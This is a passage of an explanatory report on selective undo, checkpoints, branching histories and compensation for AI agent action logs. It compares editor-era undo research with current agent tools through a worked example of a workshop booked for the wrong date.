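# Selective undo and history models for AI agent action logs

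## What undo does, and what an agent's action log records

The undo command reverses the effect of an earlier action in a computer program. Programmers built the first versions around 1970, and many early ones reversed only the latest action. Prakash and Knister name the text editor Bravo as an example in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*. Later editors let people go back through a series of actions, and from the 1980s researchers worked out ways to reverse one action in the middle of the series while keeping the later ones. The researchers were mostly thinking of a person editing a document.

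An AI agent here is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a spreadsheet program or an email account. A step is one tool call with its arguments and result. An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at its work, so a mistake often comes to light only after the agent has built on it. The bad step is the one the user wants to reverse, and the later work is everything the agent did after it. Some of the later work used what the bad step produced, and some had nothing to do with the mistake. The question is how far the user can reverse the bad step without losing the good later work.

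### Operations, states and inverses

The basic vocabulary comes from research on editors. The state of a document is its whole content at one moment. An operation is a command that turns one state into another. The history list records those operations in the order the program ran them. If the list is A, B, C, D, running the four in sequence from the state before A must give the current state. An inverse is an operation that cancels the effect of another.

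Prakash and Knister, who built undo into a toolkit for multi-user editors, give a small example of what a history list has to contain. The command DelChar(10) deletes the character at position 10, so it turns "attendants" into "attendant". It would also turn "attendant." with a full stop into "attendant", and the history list would contain the same entry. Because different texts can lead to the same result, the command and the result are not enough to recover the original. Storing the operation as DelChar(10, c), where c is the deleted character, solves this because undo can then insert c at position 10. Insertion needs no extra information, because InsChar(4, x) already contains the position needed for its inverse, DelChar(4).

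Any command that overwrites something is in the same position as DelChar(10). "Set cell B1 to 14 May" contains the new value and not the old one. In general, a log allows exact undo of the newest operation only if the log entry and the current state together determine the previous state. (Older operations raise further difficulties, since later ones may have changed the same place.)

Prakash and Knister also assume that the document changes only through the operations on the list. An editor can nearly guarantee this because every change goes through it. An agent cannot, because its files are in an ordinary folder that other programs and people can write to, and its bookings and emails end up on machines that belong to somebody else.

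### What the log holds and what it leaves out

An agent's counterpart to the history list is its action log, the ordered record of its steps. Zheng and Yang (2027), in *TrajectoryDB*, a proposal for a database built around such records, describe how one comes about. The program that runs the agent sends the model all the text accumulated so far. The model replies, and if the reply contains a tool call, the program executes the call and adds the result to the text for the next request. The record of a run therefore holds the messages sent to the model, the model's responses, the tool calls with their arguments, the results, and some information about the running system. Often it also includes the model's name and settings. (Their own "step" is one request to the model plus whatever execution follows, which can be wider than the single tool call meant here.)

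An agent's action log holds a lot of material, in some ways more than an editor keeps, but people collect it for reasons other than undo. The six uses that Zheng and Yang list include training models, finding the cause of failures and tracking costs, but not undo.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does while it runs, illustrates the gap between what undo needs and what a log records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out which fields to record for a tool call. In spring 2026, when the conventions were still marked as in development, those fields included the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the arguments and the result. Arguments and results were opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. A log with the default settings could therefore show that a spreadsheet tool ran but not which cell it changed. Even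 with every option switched on, there was no field for the value the call overwrote or the data it drew on.

The missing record of reads matters as much as the missing old values. When an agent writes an agenda with "14 May" in the heading, the log can show the finished text, but nothing in the entry links that date to cell B1. The model may have looked the cell up again or taken the date from its own earlier call, which is still in the text it reads. Coarser links can be missing too. Zheng and Yang point out that without session identifiers, software may have to infer from shared text which requests belong to the same piece of work, and those requests can be hours or days apart. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found few record formats that combine tool calls, reads and writes of the agent's memory, and changes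 to the outside world.

*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that writes one line to a log for every tool call, including which files in the working folder the call read and wrote, with a fingerprint of each file's contents. The fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, can confirm that a saved copy is the right version but cannot restore a version that nobody saved. A record of whole files is also rather coarse for undo, since two calls can use different cells of the same spreadsheet.

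Logs also miss actions that the logging tool cannot observe. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), found that most logging tools sit inside the software that runs the agent. These tools commonly record inputs and results, but less often the agent's reasoning and permissions. A smaller group monitors the agent from outside, for example at the operating system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a rewind feature that restores files to an earlier point, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it tracks only changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools. It does not track changes made by shell commands or by most subagents (helper agents that the main one starts), and it normally misses edits from outside programs. If an agent renames a file with a shell command, for example, rewind cannot undo it.

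Nobody can fill these gaps afterwards. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, argues that auditing an agent and rolling it back both fail unless the system records, when the agent acts, where its data came from and how to recover it. Without that record, an investigator can only inspect the current values and guess at the rest.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

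Even a perfect log would not make every step undoable, because some effects cannot be reversed once they happen. Three classes of effect are enough for most purposes. An effect is reversible if the user or the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if nobody can erase it but a new action can offset it acceptably, as a refund offsets a charge. It is irreversible if neither is possible. *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses the same three classes. Its examples are, respectively, clearing a draft text field, sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification, and completing a financial settlement. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, add a class for actions that change nothing and so need no undo, such as reading a file.

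The idea of compensation is older than agents. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long database transaction into a sequence of shorter ones. The database then guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions amend the effects of those that did.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration: the system has a full record of the earlier state, whoever performs the undo already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An edit to a private spreadsheet meets all three if something saved the old contents. A room booking fails the third condition because the venue has received the booking, and the venue may also charge for a cancellation or need to approve one.

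Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi class a message deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored copy. Which class fits depends on what the message says. If it contains a password, a second message does not help, because somebody now knows the password. If it contains a wrong date, most of the harm comes when people act on it, and a prompt correction can prevent that. An email with a wrong workshop date is therefore compensable for present purposes, as long as the correction arrives before people act on the date.

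Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools that agents use and rated each by its broadest effect. Of these, 203 change something: 31 are reversible, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover (mostly because recovery needs a human or an outside process) and 115 irreversible. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because they are draft ratings made with AI assistance. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more severe. A tool's class can also change with circumstances. In their tests with the version-control program Git, the documented way of undoing a commit restored everything they measured in the ordinary case, but lost the markers of a merge that was still in progress.

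### A workshop with the wrong date

This report uses one example to compare all the undo models. A user asks an agent to organise a workshop on 21 May, and the agent takes eight steps. The attendee sheet, the agenda and the budget are local files, and the classes in the table assume that their earlier contents were saved.

| Step | What the agent does | Class of effect | Relation to step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
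| 1 | Creates an attendee sheet | Reversible | Comes before it |
| 2 | Enters 14 May in cell B1, which should be 21 May | Reversible | The bad step |
| 3 | Adds a dietary column to the sheet | Reversible | Independent |
| 4 | Books a room for the date in B1 | Compensable | Dependent |
| 5 | Corrects a budget formula | Reversible | Independent |
| 6 | Writes an agenda with the date in its heading | Reversible | Dependent |
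| 7 | Emails the date and room to 12 people | Compensable | Dependent |
| 8 | Renames the budget file | Reversible | Independent |

A dependent step is a later step that used something the bad step produced or changed. Steps 4, 6 and 7 are dependent because each passes on the wrong date. Step 7 depends on step 2 through both the date and the room, which the agent booked for the wrong day. Step 3 changes the same file as step 2 but is not dependent, because its result would have been the same whatever B1 contained.

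The sheet was new, so B1 was empty before the agent filled it in at step 2. An exact undo of that step makes B1 empty again, and someone still has to enter the right date, 21 May.

Two counts are enough to judge how well each model does:

- How many of the three independent steps (3, 5 and 8) survive? A step survives if its effect is there at the end, even if the software removed it and ran it again along the way.
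- How many of the three dependent steps (4, 6 and 7) still carry the wrong date? The booking does so while it stands for 14 May, the agenda while its heading reads 14 May, and the email until the 12 people receive a correction.

Doing nothing scores three and three. The best possible result is three survivors and no wrong dates.

Both counts are needed because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Waghmare and Sufi showed this with a text file. They saved a copy, applied an agent's edit, added a legitimate edit to a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy, which removed both edits. This happened in all four versions of the test, but the versions differed only in character set and line endings, so they amount to one result. Zhai and colleagues add two related quantities together, the cost of compensating actions and the cost of discarded steps. A single sum is convenient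 for choosing a rollback point, but it doesn't show how much of the cost came from losing good work and how much came from repairs.

There is no standard test to use instead. The survey by Wang and colleagues of work on tracing agents lists 25 benchmark entries, and none of them scores whether a system can repair a run that went wrong. The two counts are crude, though. If the undo deletes an agenda that had the wrong date, the result scores as well as an agenda with the right date, because the wrong date is gone in both cases, even though the user now has to get the deleted agenda written again.

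### Five approaches

In *Object-based Linear Undo model*, Zhou and Imamiya (1997) divide most undo models for editors into linear ones, which follow the order of the history list, and nonlinear ones, which let the user pick any command in it. Agents also change things outside the document, so there are five approaches to compare. Linear undo, like restoring a checkpoint (a saved state), returns to a point before the bad step and discards everything after that point. A branching history also goes back, but keeps the abandoned steps on a branch that the user can still reach. The inverse model applies the inverse of the bad step to the current state and leaves the later steps in place. The script model rebuilds the state by running the history again without the bad step. Compensation adds new actions, such as cancelling a room booking and sending a correction, to offset effects that nobody can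 erase.

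## Going back to an earlier point and discarding everything after it

Going back to a point before the bad step is the most common of the five approaches, though it can look like the crudest because it also discards the good work done later. One advantage is that it restores a state the document or folder was actually in, and from which work continued. Keeping some later steps and dropping others can produce a combination that nobody has ever seen or tested.

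Going back to an earlier point also doesn't require knowing which steps depend on which. Discarding every step after that point removes all the dependent steps, including those whose dependence the log doesn't record. This is a bigger advantage for agents than for editors, because an agent's log often doesn't record what each step read.

People also already understand this approach. Prakash and Knister write that in their experience most users find Emacs-style undo, which also works backwards from the newest operation, simple and intuitive. This is an impression rather than a measured result, but anyone who has used a word processor has practised undoing this way.

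### What happens to the undone operations

These undo commands differ in how far back they reach and in what happens to the undone operations when the user performs a new one. Suppose the history is A B C D E and the user realises D was a mistake. They want to undo E and D, then perform a new operation, F.

Single-step undo cannot get that far. It reverses E, and D stays out of reach. The user can usually redo E, but after F the history is A B C D F and F is the only operation the command can reverse. Prakash and Knister found this in the editor vi and in most Macintosh and Windows programs of their time. It survives in the coding tool Kiro, which has a Revert command for the file changes of the last turn only. (A turn is everything an agent does in response to one message from the user.)

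Restricted linear undo goes back as far as the history allows. The program moves each undone operation to a second list, the redo stack. If the history is A B C D E and the user undoes E and D, the history becomes A B C, and redo can bring back D and then E. If the user performs a new operation F instead, the history becomes A B C F and the program empties the redo stack, so the user can no longer recover D or E. Most desktop programs work like this, as does the coding agent Kilo. After going back, a Kilo user can redo one message at a time until they send a new message, which makes the change permanent.

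The new operation F empties the redo stack because the program first ran D on the state that A B C produced, and F may have changed something D relied on. Prakash and Knister describe an older, looser form of linear undo, used in the Interlisp programming system among others, that keeps the redo list after a new operation. The user can then redo D after F, which gives A B C F D, with E still on the redo list. This saves some work, but it produces a state that never existed before, so the user loses the main advantage of going back.

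History undo, which Prakash and Knister describe in the editor Emacs, never removes anything from the list. Each undo adds an inverse to the end. If E⁻¹ stands for the inverse of E, reversing E and D gives

A B C D E E⁻¹ D⁻¹

and F then goes on the end like any other operation. If the user later starts undoing again, the first undo reverses F, the second reverses D⁻¹ and so puts D back, and the third reverses E⁻¹ and puts E back. The list is now

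A B C D E E⁻¹ D⁻¹ F F⁻¹ D E

and the document is the same as it was after the original five operations. Every earlier state stays reachable, and the editor still needs no information about dependencies because it never skips an operation. But the user has to go back through F to recover E, so this method cannot produce a document that has both.

None of these commands can reverse D and leave E in place. If E was good work, the user has to do it again.

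### Checkpoints in coding agents

Editors usually return to an earlier point by running the inverses of the operations that came after it, which Prakash and Knister say is more efficient than saving whole states. Coding agents mostly save copies of files instead. This suits them because an agent's log often lacks the old values that an inverse would need.

The table compares four widely used tools. It draws on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* for VS Code, and Google's *Rewind* and *Checkpointing* for Gemini CLI, which has two separate features. The Cursor row combines the company's 2025 documentation with two support replies posted on its forum in spring 2026. The reply in the thread *Cursor 3* confirms that checkpoints work as before in the new version, and the reply in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*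 acknowledges a gap.

| Tool | When it saves | What the user can restore | How long the copy lasts | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Files, conversation or both | The 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, until about 30 days after the session last saved one | Shell commands, most subagent edits, most outside edits, linked files |
| Cursor | At each prompt that leads to code changes | Files | Until an automatic clean-up, with no stated period | Manual edits, some subagent edits |
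| VS Code | Before each request | Files and conversation together | No stated period | Terminal commands, network requests, deployments, outside services |
| Gemini CLI, rewind command | At each exchange with the user | Files, conversation or both | No stated period | Shell commands, manual edits |
| Gemini CLI, restore command | Before each file-changing tool call that the user approves, if the user has switched the feature on | Files and conversation together | No stated period | Anything outside the project folder |

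According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, Gemini CLI stopped serving individual accounts on June 18, 2026, but business customers with Standard or Enterprise subscriptions can still use it.

Most of these tools save a checkpoint once per prompt, not once per step, so an agent that takes 40 steps in response to one prompt leaves a single checkpoint, from before the first step. In a Cursor forum thread called *Version Control*, a user complains of often having to keep all of the agent's changes or undo everything. In the user's example, the agent makes four edits, and the fourth causes trouble but the earlier ones are worth keeping. A checkpoint before every edit would fix that, because the good edits all come before the bad one. Anthropic gives a similar example for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. If the agent refactors a file in response to the first prompt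 and adds tests in response to the second, rewinding to the second prompt keeps the refactored file and removes the tests. Rewinding cannot keep the tests while reversing the refactoring.

Incomplete restoration also weakens the argument that the restored state once existed. If a tool restores the files that the agent edited directly but not the ones it changed through shell commands, the folder ends up with a mix of files from two different times. Bugs can have the same effect. In the thread *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, a Cursor user reports that the undo button removed the chat message but left the agent's changes in the files, so the conversation no longer matched the files.

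Going back can also erase the user's own edits. Gemini CLI's restore command returns every file in the project to its saved contents, so anything the user has typed since then is lost. GitHub describes a more careful rule for its Copilot CLI agent, in which rewind skips any file that no longer matches what Copilot last wrote. This protects the user's edits, but it also leaves a bad step in place if the user has since changed the same file. However, GitHub contradicts this rule on the same page, warning that rewinding restores the entire workspace, undoing manual edits and deleting files created since. Given the contradiction, it is safer to test the feature on a spare folder before relying on it.

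A few products can restore more than files. Replit lets the user include the development database in a rollback, though not by default. Restoring the production database, which holds the live data, is a separate procedure.

Some tools also let the user reject part of the agent's work without going back to an earlier point. In VS Code, a user running the Copilot agent in the main editor window can keep or undo a single edit, a file or everything still awaiting review, without changing the conversation. Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* gives the example of a user who keeps nine correct changes to a file and undoes a tenth that is wrong. Cursor has also had file-by-file review, and a support reply in *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review* confirms that users can still accept or reject individual changes, although the newer agent window steers them towards reviewing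 the whole session at once. These controls work on pieces of changed text, and the user has to work out which pieces belong together. In VS Code they also cover only edits made with supported tools, so changes made by a terminal command do not appear for review.

### An undo journal that saves old contents

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running agents, developed at Amazon, that saves old values as the agent works. Before a file tool writes anything, L3M copies the file's existing contents into Git's storage. At the end of the turn it saves that turn's copies in one commit, and a journal records where the agent's branches pointed. Rewinding to an earlier turn restores the saved contents of every file that has changed since and resets the branches.

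L3M is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about code, and it includes a proof that this kind of undo works for a single write. If a write *o* turns state *s* into state *s′*, then applying the reverse of *o* to *s′* gives *s* again. In the model used for the proof, each write records the contents the file must have beforehand and the contents it will have afterward, and the reverse swaps the two. If something else has changed the file since the write, the contents don't match and the reverse doesn't run. The proof explicitly assumes that Git returns the same bytes it stored.

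This result is enough for linear undo. Reversing the newest write restores the exact state that the previous write left, so the result applies again to that write, and so on back to the chosen point. The result does not extend to reversing an old write on its own, because later writes may have changed the same contents, in which case the current state is no longer the *s′* that the proof starts from.

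The journal's saved contents last only until Git's routine clean-up removes them. L3M also cannot undo anything that has left the computer, such as a web request, and an agent can send requests without further review to any web host that someone has already approved.

### Letting the agent decide when to go back

In the coding tools above, the user chooses when to rewind. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, leave that choice to the agent. Their software, which they presented in August 2026, saves a checkpoint each time the model is about to make a decision. Each checkpoint is a pair,

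d_t = (c_t, s_t)

where c_t is the context, meaning the text the model reads before choosing its next step, and s_t is the state of the working folder. When the agent concludes that it is no longer making progress, it looks through a list of what happened between checkpoints and picks one, d_k, to return to. It also writes a short note about the failed attempt, such as which idea turned out to be false. The software restores s_k and c_k, adds the agent's notes to the context, and lets the agent continue from there. It takes the results of earlier steps from the log and does not run those steps again, so a web request made before the checkpoint does not go out twice.

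To test this, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 640 requirements in total. The agent could submit its work repeatedly, and each time it learned only the first requirement it had failed to meet. A run ended when the agent met all the requirements or failed at the same one five times in a row. They compared AgentRewind with three alternatives:

- Continue, in which the agent keeps working from wherever it is.
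- Restart with Experiences, in which everything returns to the initial state after a failure but the agent keeps what it learned.
- Safety Review, which is the same as Continue except that another model checks each action and can block it.

AgentRewind completed the most tasks with both models tested, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, it completed 72 of the 82 tasks (87.8%), while Continue completed 51 (62.2%). The gain over Continue was 23.2 percentage points in a second agent program and 15.8 in a third. It was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, where AgentRewind completed 83.1% of the tasks, Continue 78.7% and Restart with Experiences 70.8%.

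In a further experiment, Zhuang and colleagues copied 50 runs in which Continue had got stuck, so that Continue and AgentRewind could start from the same point, and gave both methods the same prompt to try something different. Continue rescued 8% of the runs and AgentRewind rescued 30%. Going back helped, but most runs stayed stuck with either method.

They also tested the system with parts switched off one at a time. When the software restored the context but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for an agent that never went back. An agent whose context doesn't match its files may do worse than one that carries on without going back. The success rate was 65.9% with only context restoration switched off, and 51.2% with only the notes switched off.

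In one case, the agent had to repair a software library and then generate a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. It repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. Continue could not recreate them exactly and met nine of the ten requirements. Restart with Experiences recovered the files each time but lost the repairs, and none of its 26 attempts succeeded. AgentRewind met all ten requirements because it went back to just before the catalogue program ran, which recovered the files and kept the repairs.

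Linear undo suits that case because the good work came before the bad step, whereas most of the good work in the workshop example comes after it. The experiments measured whether the agent finished the task, not how much good later work it discarded. They also relied on automatic checks to alert the agent to errors, but in the workshop example the error goes undetected until the user notices the date.

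### The workshop after a restore

Suppose the user notices the wrong date after step 8 and the tool restores all the local files to their state just before step 2. The attendee sheet still exists, with B1 empty, but its dietary column is gone. The budget file has its old name and its old, faulty formula again. The agenda no longer exists. The venue still has a booking for 14 May, and 12 people still have an email with that date.

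The restore discards all three independent steps, which were good, and removes only one wrong date, from an agenda heading the user could have retyped in a few seconds. Two of the three dependent steps still have the wrong date.

The products in the table may produce an even worse result. If the user asked for the whole workshop in one prompt, the checkpoints in Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code date from before step 1, so restoring one also removes the attendee sheet. If the agent renamed the budget file with a shell command, Claude Code would probably bring back the old file with the faulty formula and leave the renamed one beside it. The user would then have two budget files and need to know which was right.

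Gemini CLI's restore command fits this example best. If the feature was on and the agent entered the date with a file-editing tool, the user could go back to just before step 2. The command also proposes the undone tool call again, so the user could change 14 May to 21 May before it ran. The user would still lose the other local changes and need to correct the booking and the email separately.

### When the lost work is cheap to replace

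Defenders of checkpoints can reply that this matters little if the tool saves often and the agent can quickly redo the work. Cline's *Checkpoints* makes this case for a coding agent that saves a snapshot every time it changes a file or runs a command. Cline claims that mistakes then do almost no harm, so users can let the agent work fast instead of carefully reviewing every change.

Frequent checkpoints reduce only part of the loss. Let *b* be the number of the bad step, *n* the step the agent has reached when someone notices, and *c* the number of good steps between the bad step and the last checkpoint before it. Going back to that checkpoint discards *c* + (*n* − *b*) steps besides the bad one. More frequent checkpoints can bring *c* down to zero, but *n* − *b* depends on how soon someone notices. In the workshop example, *n* − *b* is six, so a checkpoint before every step would preserve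 only the attendee sheet.

The second part of the reply is that the agent can redo those six steps in a minute or two, which is often true. When the work consists of small edits to local files and the instructions are clear, a second attempt may take less effort than working out which parts of the first to keep. But the model does the work anew, and the result may differ. Zhuang and colleagues ran each combination of task, method and model three times, and in 166 of 656 combinations the three runs did not all end with the same verdict. Those were long engineering tasks, so the figure is weak evidence about correcting one budget formula, but it does show that a good first result doesn't guarantee a good second one. The user may also have to check the new version of work they had already approved. Zhuang and colleagues set no overall limit on time, steps or tokens (the units of text that models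 process), so their success rates alone do not show that going back is quick or uses few tokens.

Steps that affect other people are harder to repeat. If the agent redoes the workshop task from step 2, it will book a room for 21 May, but the first booking will remain until somebody cancels it. The 12 people will get a second email, and unless it explains that the date has changed, they may not know which date is correct.

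The defenders' reply is therefore strongest for an agent that edits code and runs good tests after every change. Mistakes tend to show up within a step or two, the tool can restore the files, and the tests can check the second attempt. The reply is much weaker for an agent that works unattended for hours or sends messages along the way.

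## Keeping the abandoned line of work as a branch

A program with a branching history can go back to an earlier point without deleting or overwriting the later work. It keeps the undone steps on one branch and puts new steps on another, so a user who regrets an undo can return to the old branch even after doing new work. This is useful with agents because a user who did not watch an agent take 40 steps may not know what a restore will remove until after it happens.

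Branches also let people compare alternatives. A user could have the agent plan the workshop in two ways from the same starting point and keep the better result. Heer, Mackinlay and colleagues (2008) designed history tools for the data-visualization program Tableau. Their paper, *Graphical Histories for Visualization*, lists branching timelines among the tools that help people work by trial and revision.

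### Why redo has to know which branch to follow

Gordon, Leeman and Lewis (1984), in *Concepts and Implications of Interactive Recovery*, proved that two reasonable expectations of undo conflict. One is that an undo should leave everything as if the undone command had never run. The other is that a user should be able to reverse an undo made by mistake. Suppose cell B1 is empty and the user does five things:

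1. Enters 14 May
2. Undoes that
3. Enters 21 May
4. Undoes that
5. Chooses redo

If redo reverses the latest undo, B1 now reads 21 May. But if the second undo left everything as if the user had never entered 21 May, only the first two actions count, and redo must restore 14 May. B1 cannot contain both dates. The same conflict arises with any two commands that give different results from the same state, so no undo can fully meet both expectations.

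In a tree, the empty cell is one state with two branches, one for each date. Both dates are kept, but "redo" could now mean either one. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when several edits start from the same state, going directly to one of the results requires a command that specifies which.

### Undoing, skipping and redoing

Vitter (1984), in *US&R*, described an undo package built on such a tree. (The name stands for undo, skip and redo.) Take the history A B C D E again, and suppose the user undoes E and D and then performs F. Restricted linear undo would throw D and E away at this point, but US&R keeps them on a separate branch:

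```
A --- B --- C --- D --- E
             \
              F
```

The user can undo F and then redo D and E. At C, redo could mean either D or F, so US&R lists the possible meanings, in text and graphically, and the user chooses one.

The skip command makes selective undo possible. To remove D and keep E, the user undoes E and D, skips D, and redoes E. The original D and E are still in the tree, so the user can go back to them if the result is wrong:

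```
              D --- E
             /
A --- B --- C --- F
             \
              E (redone without D)
```

Vitter also lets the user perform new commands partway through redoing. In the workshop example, the user could go back to just before step 2, enter 21 May, skip step 2, and redo whichever later steps they still want.

A redone command may no longer make sense. Meyer (1997), in *Inheritance case study*, a textbook chapter on programming undo, gives the example of a user who adds a line at the end of a one-line text and then removes the second line. If the user undoes both commands, skips the first and redoes the second, there is no second line to remove, and the program may crash. Meyer thinks solutions are possible but perhaps not worth the effort.

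After a crash, the user at least knows that something went wrong. Suppose the text originally had two lines, and the first command inserted a new line between them. If the user skipped the insertion, redoing "remove the second line" would delete one of the original lines without any error.

Prakash and Knister also object that US&R has to undo and then redo every later operation to remove one old one. Other people working on the same document therefore see their work vanish and come back for no apparent reason. The same would happen to somebody editing the budget while an agent's tool undid and redid steps in a shared folder.

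### Separate timelines for separate parts of the work

Giving each part of a project its own history can avoid some of this disruption. *A Temporal Model for Multi-Level Undo and Redo* (Edwards, Igarashi and colleagues, 2000) describes how this works in Flatland, an electronic whiteboard that users divide into segments. Each segment has a local timeline, and a global timeline combines them in the order things happened. If a user works in one segment, moves to another and comes back, local undo in the first segment skips whatever happened in the second. Global undo reverses actions across the whole board, most recent first.

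In Flatland, an action can also trigger other actions. When the user draws a stroke in a map segment, the software replaces it with two parallel lines for a street. The history then contains four operations: the original stroke, its removal and the two new lines. Undoing them one at a time would show users intermediate states they were never meant to see. Edwards and colleagues therefore group an action with everything it triggered, so that undo reverses them together.

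When an action in one segment triggers changes in another, the group spans two timelines. Local undo reverses only the part in its own segment, but global undo reverses both parts together.

If the workshop files had separate timelines, the user could roll the attendee sheet back to just before step 2 without changing the budget. This would remove the dietary column, which was added later in the same file, but keep the corrected formula and the new file name. The user would keep two of the three independent steps, whereas restoring a checkpoint kept none. All three dependent steps would still have the wrong date. The user could also roll back the agenda's timeline, which would delete the agenda and leave two steps with the wrong date.

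The user would get no warning about the agenda from Flatland's groups, which record when one action triggers another. Entering a date in B1 did not trigger the agenda. The agent wrote the agenda four steps later, using a date it had read or remembered. Edwards and colleagues also worked out local and global timelines only for linear histories and left combining them with branches to future research.

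### Branching an agent's files

Early research on branching was mostly about what a person could do with the tree. Much of the work on agents is about making branch creation fast enough to use constantly, so that an agent can try several approaches at once.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a file system that creates a branch without copying the folder. Branches share the original files and use copy-on-write: when an agent first changes a file, BranchFS copies that file into the agent's branch, and later reads and writes on that branch use the copy. If the agent deletes a file, a marker on the branch hides the original. Because BranchFS works at the file-system level, it also captures changes that shell commands make in the folder, which many checkpoint products miss.

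Creating a branch took 292 microseconds (millionths of a second) for a folder of 100 files and 310 for one of 10,000. Committing a branch, which copies its changes into the parent folder, took 317 microseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2,100 for 1 MB. These are medians of ten trials on one fairly modest computer. Wang and Zheng say a call to a language model takes between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds, so even the slowest of these operations adds little. They also propose a new Linux system call to manage the programs running on each branch but have not built it.

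BranchFS, however, does not keep abandoned work for later. The parent folder is read-only while branches exist, and the first branch to commit invalidates its siblings. Wang and Zheng chose this rule to avoid the complexity of merging. It suits an agent that tries three fixes for a bug and keeps the first one that passes the tests. It is less useful to the workshop user, who notices the date only after the agent has finished. By then, the software would normally have committed the branch containing the mistake.

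### Branching a whole desktop

Agents that click and type in ordinary programs also change things that are not in any file, such as open windows and unsaved text. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forks a running desktop, including its programs, memory, files and display. The agent works in the fork while the user carries on in the original.

Huang and colleagues compared TClone with KVM, which runs virtual machines, and CRIU, which saves and restores running programs, on about 600 tasks from two benchmarks. TClone made a copy up to 4.9 times as fast as KVM and 3.4 times as fast as CRIU. Whole tasks ran up to 1.9 times as fast as with KVM and 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU. This gain was smaller because much of each task's time is spent on model calls. Creating 16 copies took about 10 seconds with TClone and more than 50 with CRIU.

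When the agent finishes, TClone can replace the user's desktop with one of the forks. If the user has been working in the meantime, it can instead merge the saved files using existing tools, and a policy or a person resolves any conflicts. It cannot merge the memory of running programs, only replace one version with another, so unsaved work in a spreadsheet program has to come from a single branch. The experiments measured speed and memory use, not whether merged files were correct.

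A fork also cannot copy the outside world. TClone closes connections to outside servers when it creates a branch, because two copies can't safely share one connection. It does not unsend emails or reverse payments. In the workshop example, both branches would share one venue and the same 12 recipients.

### Branching the agent's notes

*Git Context Controller* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies branching to the agent's record of its work. The agent can call four commands. COMMIT summarises recent progress and saves the code in Git, BRANCH starts a separate record for a different approach, MERGE brings a finished branch back, and CONTEXT retrieves earlier notes. A merge combines the summaries from both branches and joins their detailed logs, labelling each entry with the branch it came from.

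Wu and colleagues tested the system on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, with the older model Claude 4 Sonnet. Adding components one group at a time raised the success rate from 67.2% with none of them to 77.8% with everything except BRANCH and MERGE. Adding those two raised it to 80.2%. The last gain is about 12 bugs, and chance could account for some of it. The test measured only whether the agent fixed the bug, not whether it recovered good work after a bad step.

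The labels would help someone trace a wrong fact back to its branch. The combined summary is riskier because if it includes "workshop on 14 May" from the old branch, the agent may treat that date as settled, even when the files list 21 May.

### Large changes in a tree, small ones in a list

A tree that records every small adjustment soon becomes hard to use. *RaivenTracks* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping two histories. The program makes scientific charts and 3D images from plain-language requests. Each time the user runs a request, the program saves the picture's complete specification as a node in a version tree. Adjustments to the picture's settings, such as its colours, go into an ordinary undo list of up to 50 entries.

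Going back to a node recompiles the saved specification rather than having the model interpret the conversation again, which might give a different answer. (Edwards and colleagues faced a similar choice with Flatland and also stored the results, partly because rerunning the software that produced them could be slow.) The tree does not save the underlying data, so an old specification may produce a different picture if somebody has since changed a data file.

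Hugie and colleagues tried the program with three visualization researchers, who recreated four pictures in turn. The second picture added a histogram to the 3D image in the first. The third kept the 3D image but not the histogram. To make it, all three participants branched from the first picture. For the fourth, two participants branched from the second picture, which already had the histogram they needed. The other participant branched from the first picture and had to generate the histogram again. Only one participant used ordinary undo.

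The study was very small, had no comparison group, and used tasks that made branching the natural choice, so it shows little more than that people can use such a tree. Still, the repeated histogram shows why merging matters. It already existed on another branch, but the participant could not bring it across because RaivenTracks cannot merge branches. The workshop user likewise has three good steps on another branch and no way to bring them across.

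### What a merge does to the workshop files

Suppose the user goes back to just before step 2 and enters 21 May on a new branch. The dietary column, the corrected formula and the new file name still exist on the old branch, but the new branch has none of them. By the two counts, the new branch is no better than a restored checkpoint, because no independent steps survive there and two dependent steps still have the wrong date.

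Copying whole files from the old branch recovers some of the abandoned work. The budget hasn't changed on the corrected branch, so the user can recover steps 5 and 8 by copying the old version. Copying the old attendee sheet would restore the dietary column, but it would also restore the 14 May date.

Git and similar tools usually combine changes within a file using a three-way merge. The program compares both branches with their common ancestor, here the state just after step 1. If an item has changed in only one branch, the program takes the changed version. If it has changed in the same way in both, the program keeps that change. If the changes differ, the program reports a conflict for someone to resolve. The table shows the result for a merge program that can compare individual cells.

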